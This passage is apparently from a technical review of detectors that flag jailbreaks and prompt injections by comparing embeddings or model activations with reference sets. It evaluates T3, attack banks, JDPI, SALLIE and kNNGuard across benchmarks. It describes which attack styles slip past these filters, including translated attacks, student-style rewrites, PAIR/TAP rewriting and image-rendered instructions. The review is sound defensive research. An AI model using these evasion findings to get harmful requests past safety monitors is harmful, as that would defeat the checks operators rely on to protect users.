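| Prompt | Precision | Density | Recall | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6 | 1 | 0.67 | 1 | 1 |
| 9, with 9.5 in the batch | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 9, without 9.5 in the batch | 0 | 0 | 0.33 | 1 |

The prompt at 9 hasn't moved, but its ball now has a radius of 7.4, reaching the prompt at 1.6. The ball therefore contains the reference example at 3, which changes the prompt's coverage from 0 to 1. Precision and density depend only on the prompt and the reference set, while recall and coverage also depend on the other prompts in the batch.

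The reference balls adapt to local spacing, much as the local outlier factor does for network flows. A prompt can be fairly far from its nearest reference example and still count as typical if the examples in that area are spread out. The four statistics amount to two measurements, density and recall, and a yes-or-no version of each. Precision is 1 exactly when density is above 0, and coverage is 1 exactly when recall is above 0.

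### What the theory promises

Ganguly and colleagues derive the average values of these statistics for safe prompts. If a safe test prompt y, one reference vector, and the other n − 1 test prompts all come from the same distribution, the reference vector is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to n when it and the other n − 1 prompts are sorted by distance from y. The chance that it is among the k nearest is therefore k/n, which is also the average recall. For k = 5 and n = 1,000, that is 0.005. The same argument gives an average density of 1/m, and average precision approaches 1 as the reference set grows.

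For attacks, the theory depends on where they fall. If a share α of attacks lies where safe prompts never occur, the average precision of attacks approaches 1 − α. An attack in a region that safe prompts also occupy will tend to get a precision of 1, like a safe prompt. Coverage can still help there. In a large sample, the chance that a prompt has a coverage of 1 is about

1 − exp(−k · (m/n) · q),

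where q is the density of safe prompts at that point divided by the density of test prompts. With k = 5 and m = n, the chance is 99% when the two densities are equal and 39% when safe prompts are a tenth as dense as test prompts.

These results describe averages over many prompts and assume very large samples. The formulas for attacks also assume that every prompt in the test batch is an attack. The results help explain why the statistics are informative, but they don't show how well T3 can detect a single attack among ordinary prompts.

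### From statistics to an alarm

T3 computes four statistics from each of three encoders, giving twelve numbers per prompt. To learn what these numbers normally look like, Ganguly and colleagues randomly split the safe prompts in half, so that no prompt counts as its own neighbour. The earlier image detector similarly split the ordinary images into thirds, using one as the reference, one as a mock test batch, and one as held-out data for the real test.

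They then fit a small density model to the twelve numbers. One version uses a Gaussian mixture model (GMM), which describes the data as a sum of 1 to 64 bell-shaped clouds, with the number chosen by a standard statistical criterion. A prompt's anomaly score rises as its numbers become less probable under the model. The other version uses a one-class SVM. The encoders stay frozen, but the operator still has to fit this last stage.

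The density model scores how normal a prompt's relation to its neighbours is, without using the embeddings themselves. In principle, it could therefore pass a prompt on an unfamiliar topic or flag one on a familiar topic.

### What T3 caught and missed

Ganguly and colleagues define FPR@95 as a rate of false alarms, but their figures fit the other convention, the share of harmful prompts that pass when 95% of safe prompts do. In one test, with 250 held-out safe prompts and 46 attacks, they reported 4.35%, which matches 2 of the attacks but no whole number of the safe prompts. In another, with 1,500 safe prompts and 600 harmful ones, the reported 22.17% matches 133 of the harmful prompts but no whole number of the safe ones.

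The difference matters to an operator because it changes how many safe prompts T3 would flag. T3's best-known figure is an FPR@95 of 2.0% on OffensEval, a set of offensive tweets. By the paper's definition, T3 would flag 2.0% of safe prompts while catching 95% of the tweets. By the reading that fits the numbers, it flags 5% of safe prompts while missing 2.0% of the tweets.

Each cell in the next table gives the AUROC, followed by the reported FPR@95. OffensEval and Davidson contain tweets, and RealToxicityPrompts contains web text. The other benchmarks contain harmful requests and questions for chatbots.

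| Benchmark | T3 with GMM | T3 with one-class SVM | Plain k-NN | Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OffensEval | 0.99, 2.5% | 0.99, 2.0% | 0.80, 90.0% | 0.73, 96.5% |
| Davidson | 0.99, 3.7% | 0.99, 3.5% | 0.77, 94.3% | 0.63, 97.6% |
| RealToxicityPrompts | 0.93, 18.1% | 0.97, 16.7% | 0.80, 83.0% | 0.63, 95.8% |
| AdvBench | 0.97, 15.8% | 0.96, 17.3% | 0.42, 100% | 0.27, 99.8% |
| JailbreakBench | 0.76, 53.6% | 0.86, 45.4% | 0.67, 95.6% | 0.54, 96.3% |
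| HarmBench | 0.76, 67.0% | 0.81, 58.5% | 0.56, 95.5% | 0.41, 99.0% |
| MaliciousInstruct | 0.83, 59.0% | 0.76, 68.0% | 0.38, 100% | 0.22, 100% |
| BeaverTails | 0.73, 78.5% | 0.61, 87.6% | 0.22, 99.7% | 0.25, 99.7% |
| XSTest | 0.68, 81.4% | 0.58, 87.6% | 0.45, 100% | 0.23, 100% |

Plain k-NN would not be useful for detecting these harmful requests. On four of the six chatbot benchmarks its AUROC is below 0.5, so the harmful prompts tend to be closer to the reference set than held-out safe prompts are. This is probably because many of the harmful prompts are short and plainly worded, like many of the instructions in the reference set. Reversing the score wouldn't fix this, because the same detector has an AUROC of about 0.8 on toxic text in the normal direction.

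T3 beats both baselines in every test, but its results vary widely. It is excellent on the tweets, perhaps partly because tweets don't look like instructions, and it does well on AdvBench. On JailbreakBench it misses at least 45% of the harmful prompts. On XSTest, whose unsafe questions are worded like safe ones, it is only modestly better than chance. Neither density model is consistently better than the other, and an operator without recorded attacks would have no good way to choose between them.

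Ganguly and colleagues also compare T3 with classifiers trained to recognise harmful content. They say that T3's figure on OffensEval is 37 times lower than that of the best baseline, a classifier called DuoGuard, at 75.2%. But their own results include a better baseline, Google's Perspective API, which rates text for toxicity. It had 51.7% on OffensEval and 10.7% on Davidson, so T3's figures are about 26 and 3 times lower. On a set of online comments, Perspective did slightly better than T3. On the six chatbot benchmarks, T3 had the highest AUROC on AdvBench and JailbreakBench, but at least one trained classifier beat it on each of the other four. DuoGuard's AUROC on XSTest was 0.84.

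Some of the other tests are weaker evidence than they first appear:

- OR-Bench measures how often a safety system rejects harmless prompts that sound dangerous. T3 reached an AUROC of 0.93 on it, but Ganguly and colleagues had replaced the usual reference set with 3,500 harmless prompts from OR-Bench itself. The test therefore shows that T3 can learn what borderline harmless prompts look like, not that a T3 detector with a general reference set would leave them alone.
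- On WildGuardMix, a mixture of ordinary and adversarial prompts, T3 reached 0.86 to 0.89 and missed more than a third of the targets in the part that people had labelled. Ganguly and colleagues counted a prompt as a target if it was harmful or if it was adversarial in style. A harmless prompt in a jailbreak format would count as a correct detection, which favours a detector of unusual text.
- With harmful prompts in 14 languages, the one-class SVM version stayed between 0.977 and 0.982. Such steady results are impressive, though an operator would also need to know how often T3 flags harmless prompts in each language.

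Ganguly and colleagues tried to improve T3 in two ways, but both made detection worse. In one, they had a language model write a safety analysis of each prompt, then added it to the start of the prompt before embedding. AUROC on OR-Bench fell from 0.93 to 0.86, probably because the analysis made borderline harmless prompts look more like harmful ones. In the other, they replaced the balls with ellipsoids that followed the local shape of the data. Because the space had so many dimensions, the ellipsoids became extremely elongated, and detection fell almost to chance.

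The choice of encoder may also matter more than the paper suggests. It reports that T3 remained strong with other encoders, but the one-class SVM version's figure on OffensEval rose from 2.0% to about 40% in tests with larger encoders, of 4 billion and 8 billion parameters. That version still did better than the other distance-based methods in those tests, but the paper doesn't explain why its performance dropped.

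### How much comes from the other test prompts

An ablation, in which Ganguly and colleagues removed some of the statistics, shows where T3's accuracy comes from. They ran it on four benchmarks:

| Statistics used | AUROC | Reported FPR@95 |
|---|---|---|
| Precision and density | 0.95–0.97 | 20.8–34.9% |
| Recall and coverage | 0.98–1.00 | 0.1–3.9% |
| All four | 1.00 | 0.1–1.6% |

Precision and density compare a single prompt with the reference set, as plain k-NN does. T3 misses between a fifth and a third of harmful prompts when it uses only these two measures. Recall and coverage also use the other test prompts, and with them alone T3 misses a few percent. Adding precision and density helps only a little.

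In the ablation, all four statistics together missed at most 1.6% on every benchmark, including RealToxicityPrompts. They missed 17 to 18% on that benchmark in the main results, so the set-up must have differed. The ranking of the statistics is probably more reliable than the exact numbers.

T3 separates AdvBench prompts from safe prompts with an AUROC of 0.97, even though the AdvBench prompts are slightly closer to the reference set by plain k-NN distance. This may be because many AdvBench prompts are close variations on the same few requests. Prompts this similar to each other have small balls that contain no reference examples, so their recall and coverage drop to 0, as with the prompts at 9 and 9.5 in the example. If so, T3 detects AdvBench partly because many similar attacks arrive together, which would not happen on a service where attacks are rare.

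Still, precision and density alone miss far fewer harmful prompts than plain k-NN did on toxic text, where it missed more than 80% on every benchmark. Some of the improvement therefore seems to come from using three encoders and adapting the size of the balls to local spacing. Ganguly and colleagues did not test this directly by running plain k-NN on all three encoders and comparing it with the two statistics on the same data.

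### Harmful text that resembles safe text

Detection is easy when the unusual inputs have little in common with the reference set. Nearly every method that Ganguly and colleagues tried was close to perfect at distinguishing texts about cooking or philosophy from a reference set of mathematics problems.

At the other extreme, they used HH-RLHF, a dataset of paired chatbot responses in which a person chose one and rejected the other. They treated the chosen responses as safe and the rejected ones as harmful. Every method, including T3, had an AUROC of about 0.5. The cosine similarity between chosen and rejected responses was above 0.95, a distance of less than 0.32, and some pairs differed by only a word.

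Ganguly and colleagues blame the reference data. The chosen responses contain profanity and other toxic material, so T3 treats such material as typical. This is probably part of the explanation, but two almost identical responses will have similar vectors however clean the reference set is, and the experiment doesn't separate the two causes. The labels are also a problem, because a person may reject a response for being unhelpful or badly written rather than harmful. The result is strong evidence that distance can't track small differences in content, but weaker evidence about whether it can detect attacks.

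Ganguly and colleagues contrast this failure with T3's success against HILL, a jailbreak method that rewrites a harmful request as a student's question. For example, a request for instructions to make a weapon might become a chemistry student's request to understand a reaction. With 1,250 Dolly prompts as the reference set, T3 reached an AUROC of 0.98 and missed 2 of 46 attacks. They conclude that T3 works even on attacks that imitate safe questions, as long as the reference set is safe. They suspect that harmful intent leaves unusual patterns in the wording.

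The test is too small to be conclusive, since missing two of 46 attacks is consistent with a true miss rate as high as 15%. The comparison also mixes intent with style. All the attacks came from one rewriting method and all the safe prompts came from Dolly, so T3 could have separated them by the phrasing of the student's question without detecting harm. The test needed a control set of harmless questions in the same style, such as a real chemistry student's question about a reaction. If T3 flagged those as often as the attacks, its 0.98 would measure how unusual the style was.

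## Comparing prompts with a bank of known attacks

A detector can also store known attacks and flag any new prompt that lies close to one of them. A harmless question in an unusual style then passes unless it resembles an attack. But the operator has to collect attacks in advance, and a new kind of attack passes if it resembles nothing in the collection. In tests, such detectors have caught most attacks that reuse familiar templates but few of the more varied ones. Training the encoder on labelled prompts improves detection considerably, though accuracy drops sharply on prompts from sources not used in training.

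### Flagging what resembles an attack

The simplest version of the rule considers only the stored attack closest to the new prompt. Alanova and colleagues use this version with their semantic codebook, the bank of 13,811 English attack prompts. If the closest attack has a cosine similarity of 0.70 to the new prompt, the prompt is blocked at a threshold of 0.66 but allowed at 0.79.

The operator can look up which stored attack set off an alarm. This helps close the "semantic gap" that Sommer and Paxson described in network security.

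A match is informative only if the stored prompts are attacks. The first stage of *GuardrailAgent* (Chang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) uses a bank of about 2,400 prompts from public collections, and the system also uses language models to analyse prompts and replies. The system flagged 1.6% of 1,000 harmless prompts. One flagged prompt was a request for a simple debugging exercise for interns, and its closest match in the bank was an instruction to act as a "Coding Mentor". Another was a request for a one-day itinerary in Rome, which matched a template for planning a trip. Both stored prompts came from a public jailbreak collection, but the parts printed in the paper look harmless.

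Alanova and colleagues cleaned their bank more carefully. They started with 15,237 prompts labelled unsafe and removed duplicates, very short prompts and malformed ones. They kept a prompt only if at least one of two classifiers trained to recognise unsafe prompts agreed with the label.

### One English bank, four languages

Translating an attack can help it get past a model's safety training. In one of Alanova and colleagues' tests, with no filter in place, 14 of 500 English attacks succeeded against Qwen3-4B, a small open model. When Google Translate translated the same attacks into Russian, 60 succeeded, and when M2M100, a weaker translation model, did, 214 succeeded. A multilingual encoder places translations of the same text close together, so an operator might need only an English bank rather than attacks collected in every language.

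To find out, they tested prompts in English, Russian, Chinese and Arabic, using both translation systems and three encoders. Two of their four benchmarks, Prompt-Injection-Safety and Safe-Guard, consist mainly of prompt injections and familiar jailbreak templates. The other two, JailbreakBench and NVIDIA's Aegis 2.0, cover a wider range of harmful requests, many of which follow no template. The table shows the results for the BGE-M3 encoder.

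| Benchmark | AUROC, English | TPR at 1% FPR, English | TPR at 1% FPR, translated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe-Guard | 0.99 | 91.9% | 78.5–87.7% |
| Prompt-Injection-Safety | 0.83 | 25.6% | 20.1–22.8% |
| JailbreakBench | 0.62 or 0.72 | 23.0% | 14.0–21.0% |
| Aegis 2.0 | 0.62 | 3.3% | 4.5–6.4% |

The paper gives two AUROCs for JailbreakBench with the same encoder, 0.62 in its main results and 0.72 in its comparison of encoders, and neither is good.

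The benchmark affected detection much more than the language did. On Safe-Guard, translation lowered the true positive rate by 4 to 13 percentage points, so an English bank works for other languages when the attacks resemble its contents. On Aegis 2.0, the detector missed more than 93% of attacks in every language.

The gap can't be due only to the variety of the attacks, which is the explanation Alanova and colleagues give. The detector caught only a quarter of the attacks in Prompt-Injection-Safety at a 1% false positive rate, even though the bank came from that dataset. The trouble seems to be that many of the dataset's safe prompts are also close to stored attacks. To let 99% of the safe prompts through, the operator has to set the threshold so high that most attacks pass as well.

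JailbreakBench has a similar problem by design. Its harmless half includes requests to explain how to dispose of hazardous medical waste and to write a fictional biography of an identity thief. *What Intermediate Layers Know* (2026) describes a different kind of detector, based on how a model's uncertainty changes from layer to layer. That detector also separated attacks less well from these prompts than from routine requests. JailbreakBench has only 100 harmless prompts, so a single one determines the 1% threshold.

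The choice of encoder matters most when the operator can tolerate few false alarms. On JailbreakBench prompts translated into Arabic with Google Translate, multilingual-e5-large had a slightly higher AUROC than BGE-M3 (0.73 against 0.70). But at a false positive rate of 1%, multilingual-e5-large caught 5% of attacks and BGE-M3 caught 21%. On Aegis 2.0, no encoder caught more than 7.3% in any language.

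Alanova and colleagues also measured how many attacks still succeeded against three language models behind the filter. On average, the filter cut successful attacks by 96% on Prompt-Injection-Safety, 50% on Safe-Guard, 44% on JailbreakBench and 19% on Aegis 2.0. The 96% figure comes from a much looser threshold than the true positive rate of 25.6% does. For example, 5 of the 500 attacks that M2M100 had translated into Russian still succeeded against Qwen3-4B. These made up 62.5% of the attacks that passed the filter, so 8 had passed and the filter had blocked 98%. At a false positive rate of 1%, it would have blocked about 22%.

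In a smaller test, described in *Analysis of LLMs Against Prompt Injection and Jailbreak Attacks*, Jaiswal, Pratap and colleagues (2026) used a bank of known attacks to filter prompts to several small open models. About 25–30% of attacks still succeeded against the larger of these models. The tests without a filter used different prompts, so the result doesn't show how many attacks the filter stopped.

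### Why a larger bank catches more and flags more

Adding a prompt to the bank can raise a new input's highest similarity to any stored prompt but can never lower it. At a fixed threshold, the detector therefore still flags every input it flagged before, and may flag more. It flags everything within a certain distance of each stored attack, including some harmless inputs.

Alanova and colleagues tested this using a random part of their bank. Each table cell gives the true positive rate for English prompts, followed by the false positive rate.

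| Benchmark | A quarter of the bank | The full bank |
|---|---|---|
| Safe-Guard | 82.4%, 0.7% | 94.0%, 1.8% |
| Prompt-Injection-Safety | 94.8%, 63.2% | 98.1%, 80.1% |
| JailbreakBench | 62.0%, 28.0% | 80.0%, 55.0% |
| Aegis 2.0 | 16.9%, 5.5% | 28.8%, 11.8% |

The larger bank is clearly worth having on Safe-Guard. On Prompt-Injection-Safety, a bank four times as large caught 3 more of every 100 attacks but also flagged 17 more of every 100 safe prompts.

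These results are for a threshold of 0.66, which Alanova and colleagues propose as a single setting for all languages. They chose it to keep the false positive rate near 1%, but with the full bank, the rate for English prompts ranged from 1.8% to 80.1%. Keeping the rate near 1% for English prompts required a threshold of 0.68 on Safe-Guard and 0.81 on JailbreakBench. Operators therefore have to set the threshold using harmless prompts from their own service.

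Part of the apparent benefit of a larger bank comes from keeping the threshold fixed as the bank grows. On JailbreakBench, the detector caught 62% of attacks and flagged 28% of safe prompts with a quarter of the bank. With the full bank and the threshold raised to about 0.71, it caught 56% of attacks and flagged 22% of safe prompts. The difference between the two rates is 34 points in both cases, so the other 10,000 or so stored attacks seem to have added little beyond what a lower threshold would have. However, JailbreakBench is small, and the study did not make this comparison for the other benchmarks.

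The bank's contents may matter more than its size. In one experiment, Chang and colleagues started with an empty bank. A later stage of their system checks the model's replies, and when it catches an attack that the first stage missed, the system adds the prompt to the bank. The first stage detected 3.3% of attacks at the start and 80% after about 90 attacks had gone through the system.

The detector can learn this quickly because many attacks are nearly identical. The test set was made by applying a handful of attack methods to the same harmful requests, and several of those methods insert the request into a fixed template. After a few examples, the detector caught almost every template attack. It did much worse on PAIR and TAP, where the attacker's own language model keeps rewriting the prompt.

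The bank can also gain only attacks that the later check on replies catches. In a separate test, Chang and colleagues ran the complete system only on prompts that had drawn harmful replies from the model. The first stage missed 13.7% of these prompts, and the check on replies caught 15.9% of the missed ones, so the rest would never have reached the bank.

### What training adds

An operator with labelled prompts can train a classifier on their embeddings instead of comparing distances. *Improved Large Language Model Jailbreak Detection via Pretrained Embeddings* (Galinkin and Sablotny, 2025) tests both methods on 17,085 prompts, of which 1,580 were jailbreaks. The encoders stayed frozen for both methods. The nearest-neighbour detector stored jailbreaks and ordinary prompts together. It scored each of a new prompt's nearest neighbours as positive if it was a jailbreak and negative otherwise,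 then averaged the scores. The classifiers included a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees.

| Detector | Encoder | F1 | FPR | Jailbreaks missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbour | NV-Embed | 0.79 | 3.1% | 12.0% |
| Ten nearest neighbours | NV-Embed | 0.75 | 4.1% | 12.6% |
| Neural network | NV-Embed | 0.82 | 2.4% | 13.1% |
| Random forest | Snowflake | 0.83 | 0.9% | 21.9% |

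With the same encoder, the neural network was only slightly better than nearest-neighbour distance. The random forest raised far fewer false alarms but missed almost twice as many jailbreaks, so which is better depends on how harmful each kind of error is to the operator.

The random forest's results on other data varied widely. Its F1 was 0.96 on JailbreakHub, but those prompts come from the same research project that supplied most of the forest's training data. On ToxicChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, it missed 81% of jailbreaks. NVIDIA, citing this paper, nevertheless used the approach in *NemoGuard JailbreakDetect*, a random forest on text embeddings that the company describes as ready for commercial use.

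Training the encoder itself makes a bigger difference. Qiu and Li (2026), in *Jailbreak Detection on Large Language Models via Contrastive Prototype Structures*, fine-tune a text encoder on labelled prompts and then go back to comparing distances. Their method, JDPI, has four steps:

1. Train the encoder on pairs of prompts, so that two harmful or two benign prompts get more similar vectors than a harmful and a benign one.
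2. Divide the harmful examples into 4 to 12 clusters and do the same for the benign ones. The centre of each cluster is a prototype.
3. For a new prompt, find the cosine distance (1 minus the cosine similarity) to the nearest harmful prototype, d_h, and to the nearest benign prototype, d_b.
4. Compute the score 1 / (1 + exp((d_h − d_b) / T)) and raise an alarm if it reaches a threshold. Validation data determine the threshold and T, which controls how sharply the score changes.

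If d_h is 0.2, d_b is 0.5 and T is 0.1, the score is 0.95. The score depends only on the difference between the distances, so a prompt far from every prototype can still get a low score if it is slightly closer to a benign one. JDPI needs at most 24 comparisons per prompt, whereas an exact search of Alanova and colleagues' bank needs 13,811.

On WildGuardMix, JDPI classified 94.1% of prompts correctly, compared with 94.4% for a classifier trained on the same fine-tuned embeddings. With the original encoder, JDPI reached only 79.3%, so its accuracy depends largely on an encoder that already separates harmful prompts from benign ones. With such an encoder, comparing distances to a few prototypes works about as well as a trained classifier. JDPI used 15,846 labelled examples and the classifier used 51,846, but an operator with no recorded attacks could use neither method.

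Qiu and Li also trained the encoder to separate different kinds of harmful prompt from one another. This made the harmful clusters much more distinct, but it also moved harmful and benign prompts closer together. Detection got worse as a result, with JDPI's AUROC on WildGuardMix falling from 0.986 to 0.961.

Both detectors had an advantage on WildGuardMix because Qiu and Li pooled its original training and test data and split them again, so the test prompts came from the same mixture as the training prompts. The trained JDPI detector was 68.5% accurate on BeaverTails, a set of questions paired with answers, where labelling everything harmful would have scored 55%. On TomGibbs, where the attacks use word-substitution ciphers, it was 77.5% accurate, compared with 63% for labelling everything harmful.

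Across 12 such transfers between datasets, JDPI averaged 71.9% and the classifier 70.3%. JDPI flagged 33% of benign inputs and missed 26% of harmful ones, while the classifier flagged 47% and missed 17%. With false positive rates this high, an operator would have to retrain either detector on labelled prompts from the service it is meant to protect.

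## Using the model's own activations

A detector can compare prompts using the activations a language model produces while processing them, instead of running a separate text encoder. Activation-based detectors have caught some things that text embeddings missed completely, but in one test they were worse than a small text encoder at finding harmful requests. Most of them need labelled attacks, and there is little evidence so far on how well detection works using only distance from benign activations.

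### What activations can add

A text encoder's vector mostly reflects a prompt's topic and wording. A chat model uses its activations to produce a response, so they may also reflect what the user is asking for and how the parts of the prompt relate. Azov and colleagues cite earlier findings that a model's refusals correspond to identifiable directions in its activations, which suggests that the activations contain some information about harm.

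The clearest example comes from a task that doesn't involve attacks. *Auditing and Adapting kNNGuard for Long-Context Prompts* (Ronchetti, 2026) tested two small open models on passages, each followed by a question and an answer. The detector had to find the answers that the passage did not support. With text embeddings, its AUROC was between 0.46 and 0.56, which is about chance. With activations, it was above 0.99 on inputs of up to 256 tokens. A supported and an unsupported answer may differ by a single name or number, which barely changes a text embedding. The models' input also included an instruction to check the answer, which the text encoder did not receive, so their activations probably contained something close to a judgement of whether the answer was supported.

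Activations did worse in Ronchetti's other test, on Aegis 2.0, the varied collection of harmful requests on which Alanova and colleagues' bank of known attacks had failed. On inputs longer than 256 tokens, text embeddings beat activations in every configuration. These prompts discussed harmful topics throughout, so their wording alone revealed a lot. Activations seem more useful when the decision depends on how parts of the input relate to each other. Prompt injection may be such a case, because the same sentence can be harmless from a user and dangerous in a web page.

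An operator has to run the model itself to read its activations. A company that rents a model through an API usually receives only text. It could run a small open model alongside the rented one and use the small model's activations, an option that Azov and colleagues mention but did not test. The detector would then measure how the small model represents a prompt, which might differ from how the rented model represents it.

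### Choosing which activations to compare

SALLIE uses the last token's activation, but Azov and colleagues also tried averaging the activations of all the tokens. On text, averaging flagged more than 80% of benign inputs with both models they tested. On images, it did slightly better than the last-token version for one model, Gemma-3, and it caught about three quarters of a group of attacks that the last-token version missed entirely.

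A detector can also monitor activations while the model replies. Liu, Liu and colleagues found in *TrajGuard* that activations in certain layers carry stronger and more stable signs of a jailbreak during the reply than in the prompt. As the model writes a jailbroken reply, the activations of successive tokens move towards high-risk regions, and TrajGuard tracks them with a sliding window. The drawback is that the model has already begun to answer when TrajGuard detects the jailbreak.

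The best layers depend on the model and on the type of input. On Azov and colleagues' validation data, the layers that worked best for text were in the first half of Gemma-3 and Phi-3.5 but the second half of SmolVLM2. For images, they were in the second half of Gemma-3, the second quarter of Phi-3.5 and the last quarter of SmolVLM2. An operator therefore can't assume that a layer range that suits one model will suit another.

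Many detectors use activations from several layers. SALLIE weights the layers in its range equally, while kNNGuard gives more weight to layers that separate the two classes well. *Efficient LLM Moderation with Multi-Layer Latent Prototypes* combines prototypes from several layers. JDPI also uses prototypes, but of text embeddings.

Activations are long vectors, with 2,560 numbers per layer in Gemma-3. Principal component analysis (PCA) shortens them by keeping only the directions in which the reference activations vary most. When Azov and colleagues searched for good settings, detection worked best for all three models with vectors shortened to between 64 and 512 numbers for text, and with full vectors for images. But shortening Gemma-3's image vectors to 64 numbers reduced accuracy only slightly and cut the neighbour search from about a second to less than 50 milliseconds.

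### How well SALLIE works

SALLIE is a detector for jailbreaks and prompt injections in models that accept images as well as text. It runs each input through the model once, without generating a reply, and finds the k examples with the nearest activations at each layer. It flags the input if the share of these examples that are malicious, averaged over the layers, reaches a threshold.

For text on Phi-3.5, the best settings were five neighbours, 16 layers and a threshold of 0.65. That gives 80 votes, and about 52 of them must be malicious to raise an alarm. For images, the settings were 11 neighbours, eight layers and a threshold of 0.06, so five or six malicious votes out of 88 are enough.

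The errors reflect these thresholds. On images, SALLIE caught all 646 attacks but flagged 49 of 460 benign inputs. On text, it flagged 3 of 600 benign inputs but missed 34% of attacks. On images and text combined, Phi-3.5 had the highest F1 of the three fully tuned models at 0.87, followed by Gemma-3 at 0.84 and SmolVLM2 at 0.52.

The reference set held about 45,000 benign and 20,000 malicious examples, and Azov and colleagues used about 20,000 more to choose the settings. All the benign text in the test came from three collections (reading questions, instructions and hotel reviews) assembled by a project that also supplied a third of the benign text in the reference set. The low false-alarm rate on text may therefore not hold for ordinary chatbot traffic. The same project supplied the text injections for both the reference set and the test, yet SALLIE on Phi-3.5 missed 32% of those in the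 test.

The detector can also fail completely on one group of attacks, which the averages don't show. With Gemma-3's activations, it missed all 140 attacks in a group that Azov and colleagues made by rendering malicious instructions as images, but only 1% of another set of visual injections. With Phi-3.5's activations, it caught every attack in both groups.

### What transfers between models

Each model has its own activation space, so reference activations from one model can't be used with another. The operator has to run all the examples through the new model, but the number of neighbours, the number of PCA dimensions and the relative range of layers might carry over.

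To test whether settings transfer between models, Azov and colleagues used Gemma-3 and Phi-3.5 to choose one group of settings for text and another for images. They then compared keeping all the settings, resetting only the threshold, and tuning everything for each model. Gemma-4 is the best test of transfer because they didn't use it to choose the settings. The table shows F1 scores.

| Model and input | Shared settings | New threshold only | Fully tuned |
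|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4, text | 0.62 | 0.79 | not tested |
| Gemma-4, images | 0.68 | 0.98 | not tested |
| Gemma-3, text | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.85 |
| Gemma-3, images | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.83 |
| Phi-3.5, text | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.79 |
| Phi-3.5, images | 0.50 | 0.99 | 0.96 |

On Gemma-4, the old settings still separated attacks from benign inputs fairly well, but the old threshold was wrong. Resetting it takes little computation but still requires labelled examples, and it didn't work for every model. On SmolVLM2, no threshold for text kept false positives on the validation data below the 0.1% target.

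### Comparing votes with distances

RCS-KCD, which Hua and colleagues introduced in 2025, uses the distances to the neighbours, which vote counting ignores. It first trains a small network at each layer to separate benign and malicious activations, so it isn't training-free. Its score is the distance to the 40th-nearest benign example minus the distance to the 40th-nearest malicious one. If those distances are 0.9 and 0.5, the score is 0.4, and a higher score means the input is closer to the attacks.

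Azov and colleagues compared it with SALLIE, using the same models, reference examples and false-positive target. They also asked two commercial language models whether each input was an attack.

| Detector | F1, text | F1, images | FPR, text | FPR, images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SALLIE on Phi-3.5 | 0.79 | 0.96 | 0.5% | 11% |
| RCS-KCD on Phi-3.5 | 0.88 | 0.97 | 32% | 9% |
| SALLIE on Gemma-3 | 0.85 | 0.83 | 6% | 0% |
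| RCS-KCD on Gemma-3 | 0.74 | 0.83 | 4% | 34% |
| GPT-4.1-Mini, asked directly | 0.98 | 0.85 | 0% | 0.2% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite, asked directly | 0.97 | 0.54 | 0% | 0% |

On Phi-3.5, RCS-KCD has a higher F1 than SALLIE on text even though it flags almost a third of benign prompts. The text test contained 913 attacks and only 600 benign prompts, so the roughly 190 false alarms lowered F1 only slightly. SALLIE misses many more attacks, but it would be far more usable on a service where most prompts are harmless.

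RCS-KCD's results also varied widely between training runs, which the averages don't show. On Gemma-3, its F1 for text was 0.94 and 0.95 in two runs but 0.32 in the third. The two good runs scored higher than SALLIE, so the table doesn't show that counting votes is the better method. SALLIE does have the advantage of giving the same result every time, because it has no trained step.

For text, asking a commercial model was clearly the most accurate option, with no false alarms on 600 benign prompts. The reasons to use SALLIE on text are therefore that it costs less and doesn't have to wait for another model to write an answer. On images, SALLIE on Phi-3.5 had the higher F1.

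### kNNGuard and its small reference bank

SALLIE and RCS-KCD used tens of thousands of reference examples, while *kNNGuard* (Abdelfattah, Nasiri and Garraghan, 2026) uses 50 acceptable and 50 unacceptable prompts for each task. kNNGuard can also precede each prompt with an instruction on what the model should judge, such as whether a request is about coding.

It takes the last-token activation at several layers (nine in Ronchetti's replication) and rescales every dimension by its mean and standard deviation in the bank. At each layer, the 13 nearest examples vote, and each vote counts in proportion to one divided by its cosine distance from the prompt. kNNGuard then weights the layers by how well they separate the two classes. For each layer, it computes

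J = B / W,

where B is the squared distance between the class means and W is the spread within the classes. The layer's weight is exp(J) divided by the sum of exp(J) over all the layers. With three layers whose J is 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9, the weights are 0.23, 0.31 and 0.46. This requires only the bank, whereas SALLIE needs separate validation data to choose its layers.

A text encoder produces a second score from the same bank, and kNNGuard treats a score as more confident the further it is from 0.5. If the activations give 0.9 and the text encoder gives 0.3, their distances from 0.5 are 0.4 and 0.2. The gap between these distances exceeds the threshold of 0.1, so kNNGuard uses only the 0.9. If the activations give 0.75 instead, the gap is only 0.05, and kNNGuard blends the two scores in proportion to their confidence, which gives 0.55. Under this rule, a confident but wrong score can override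 a correct one.

Mindgard's *kNNGuard* (2026), the security company's summary of its research with Lancaster University, reports an average F1 of 87.4% across six domains. The method appears to be strongest at keeping a chatbot on topic, as its best scores were in the three domains that concern a prompt's topic, with 99.1% for coding instructions, 99.3% for code outputs and 95.3% for medical prompts. If 87.4% is a simple average, the other three domains (general safety, jailbreaks and prompt injection) average about 77%. That is slightly below the 79.2% that Mindgard reports for NVIDIA's trained Safety Guard V2 on the domains relevant to it, though those may not be the same three.

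kNNGuard took about 47 milliseconds per prompt, compared with 126 for NVIDIA's topic classifier and 455 for its safety classifier. Mindgard built a bank of 100 prompts in 8 seconds and contrasts this with almost seven hours of fine-tuning. The fine-tuning used 13,854 prompts, however. On the same number of prompts, kNNGuard needed about seven minutes, which is still 60 times faster.

### Why long prompts cause trouble

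Ronchetti's audit found that kNNGuard's activation score performs much worse on prompts longer than those in its bank. The table shows the average AUROC of two models on Aegis 2.0 prompts longer than 1,000 tokens.

| Set-up | Activations | Text embeddings | Both combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank of short prompts | 0.55 | 0.79 | 0.72 |
| Separate bank for longer prompts | 0.72 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| The same, scored in 256-token steps with a newer text encoder | 0.83 | 0.85 | 0.85 |

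A separate bank helps because activations shift as a prompt gets longer. In the task about unsupported answers, Ronchetti compared the average activation of the short benign examples with that of new benign inputs. For one model, the cosine similarity was 0.84 when the new inputs were also short and 0.26 when they exceeded 1,000 tokens. Differences in subject matter may explain some of that drop, since the longer passages probably came from other collections.

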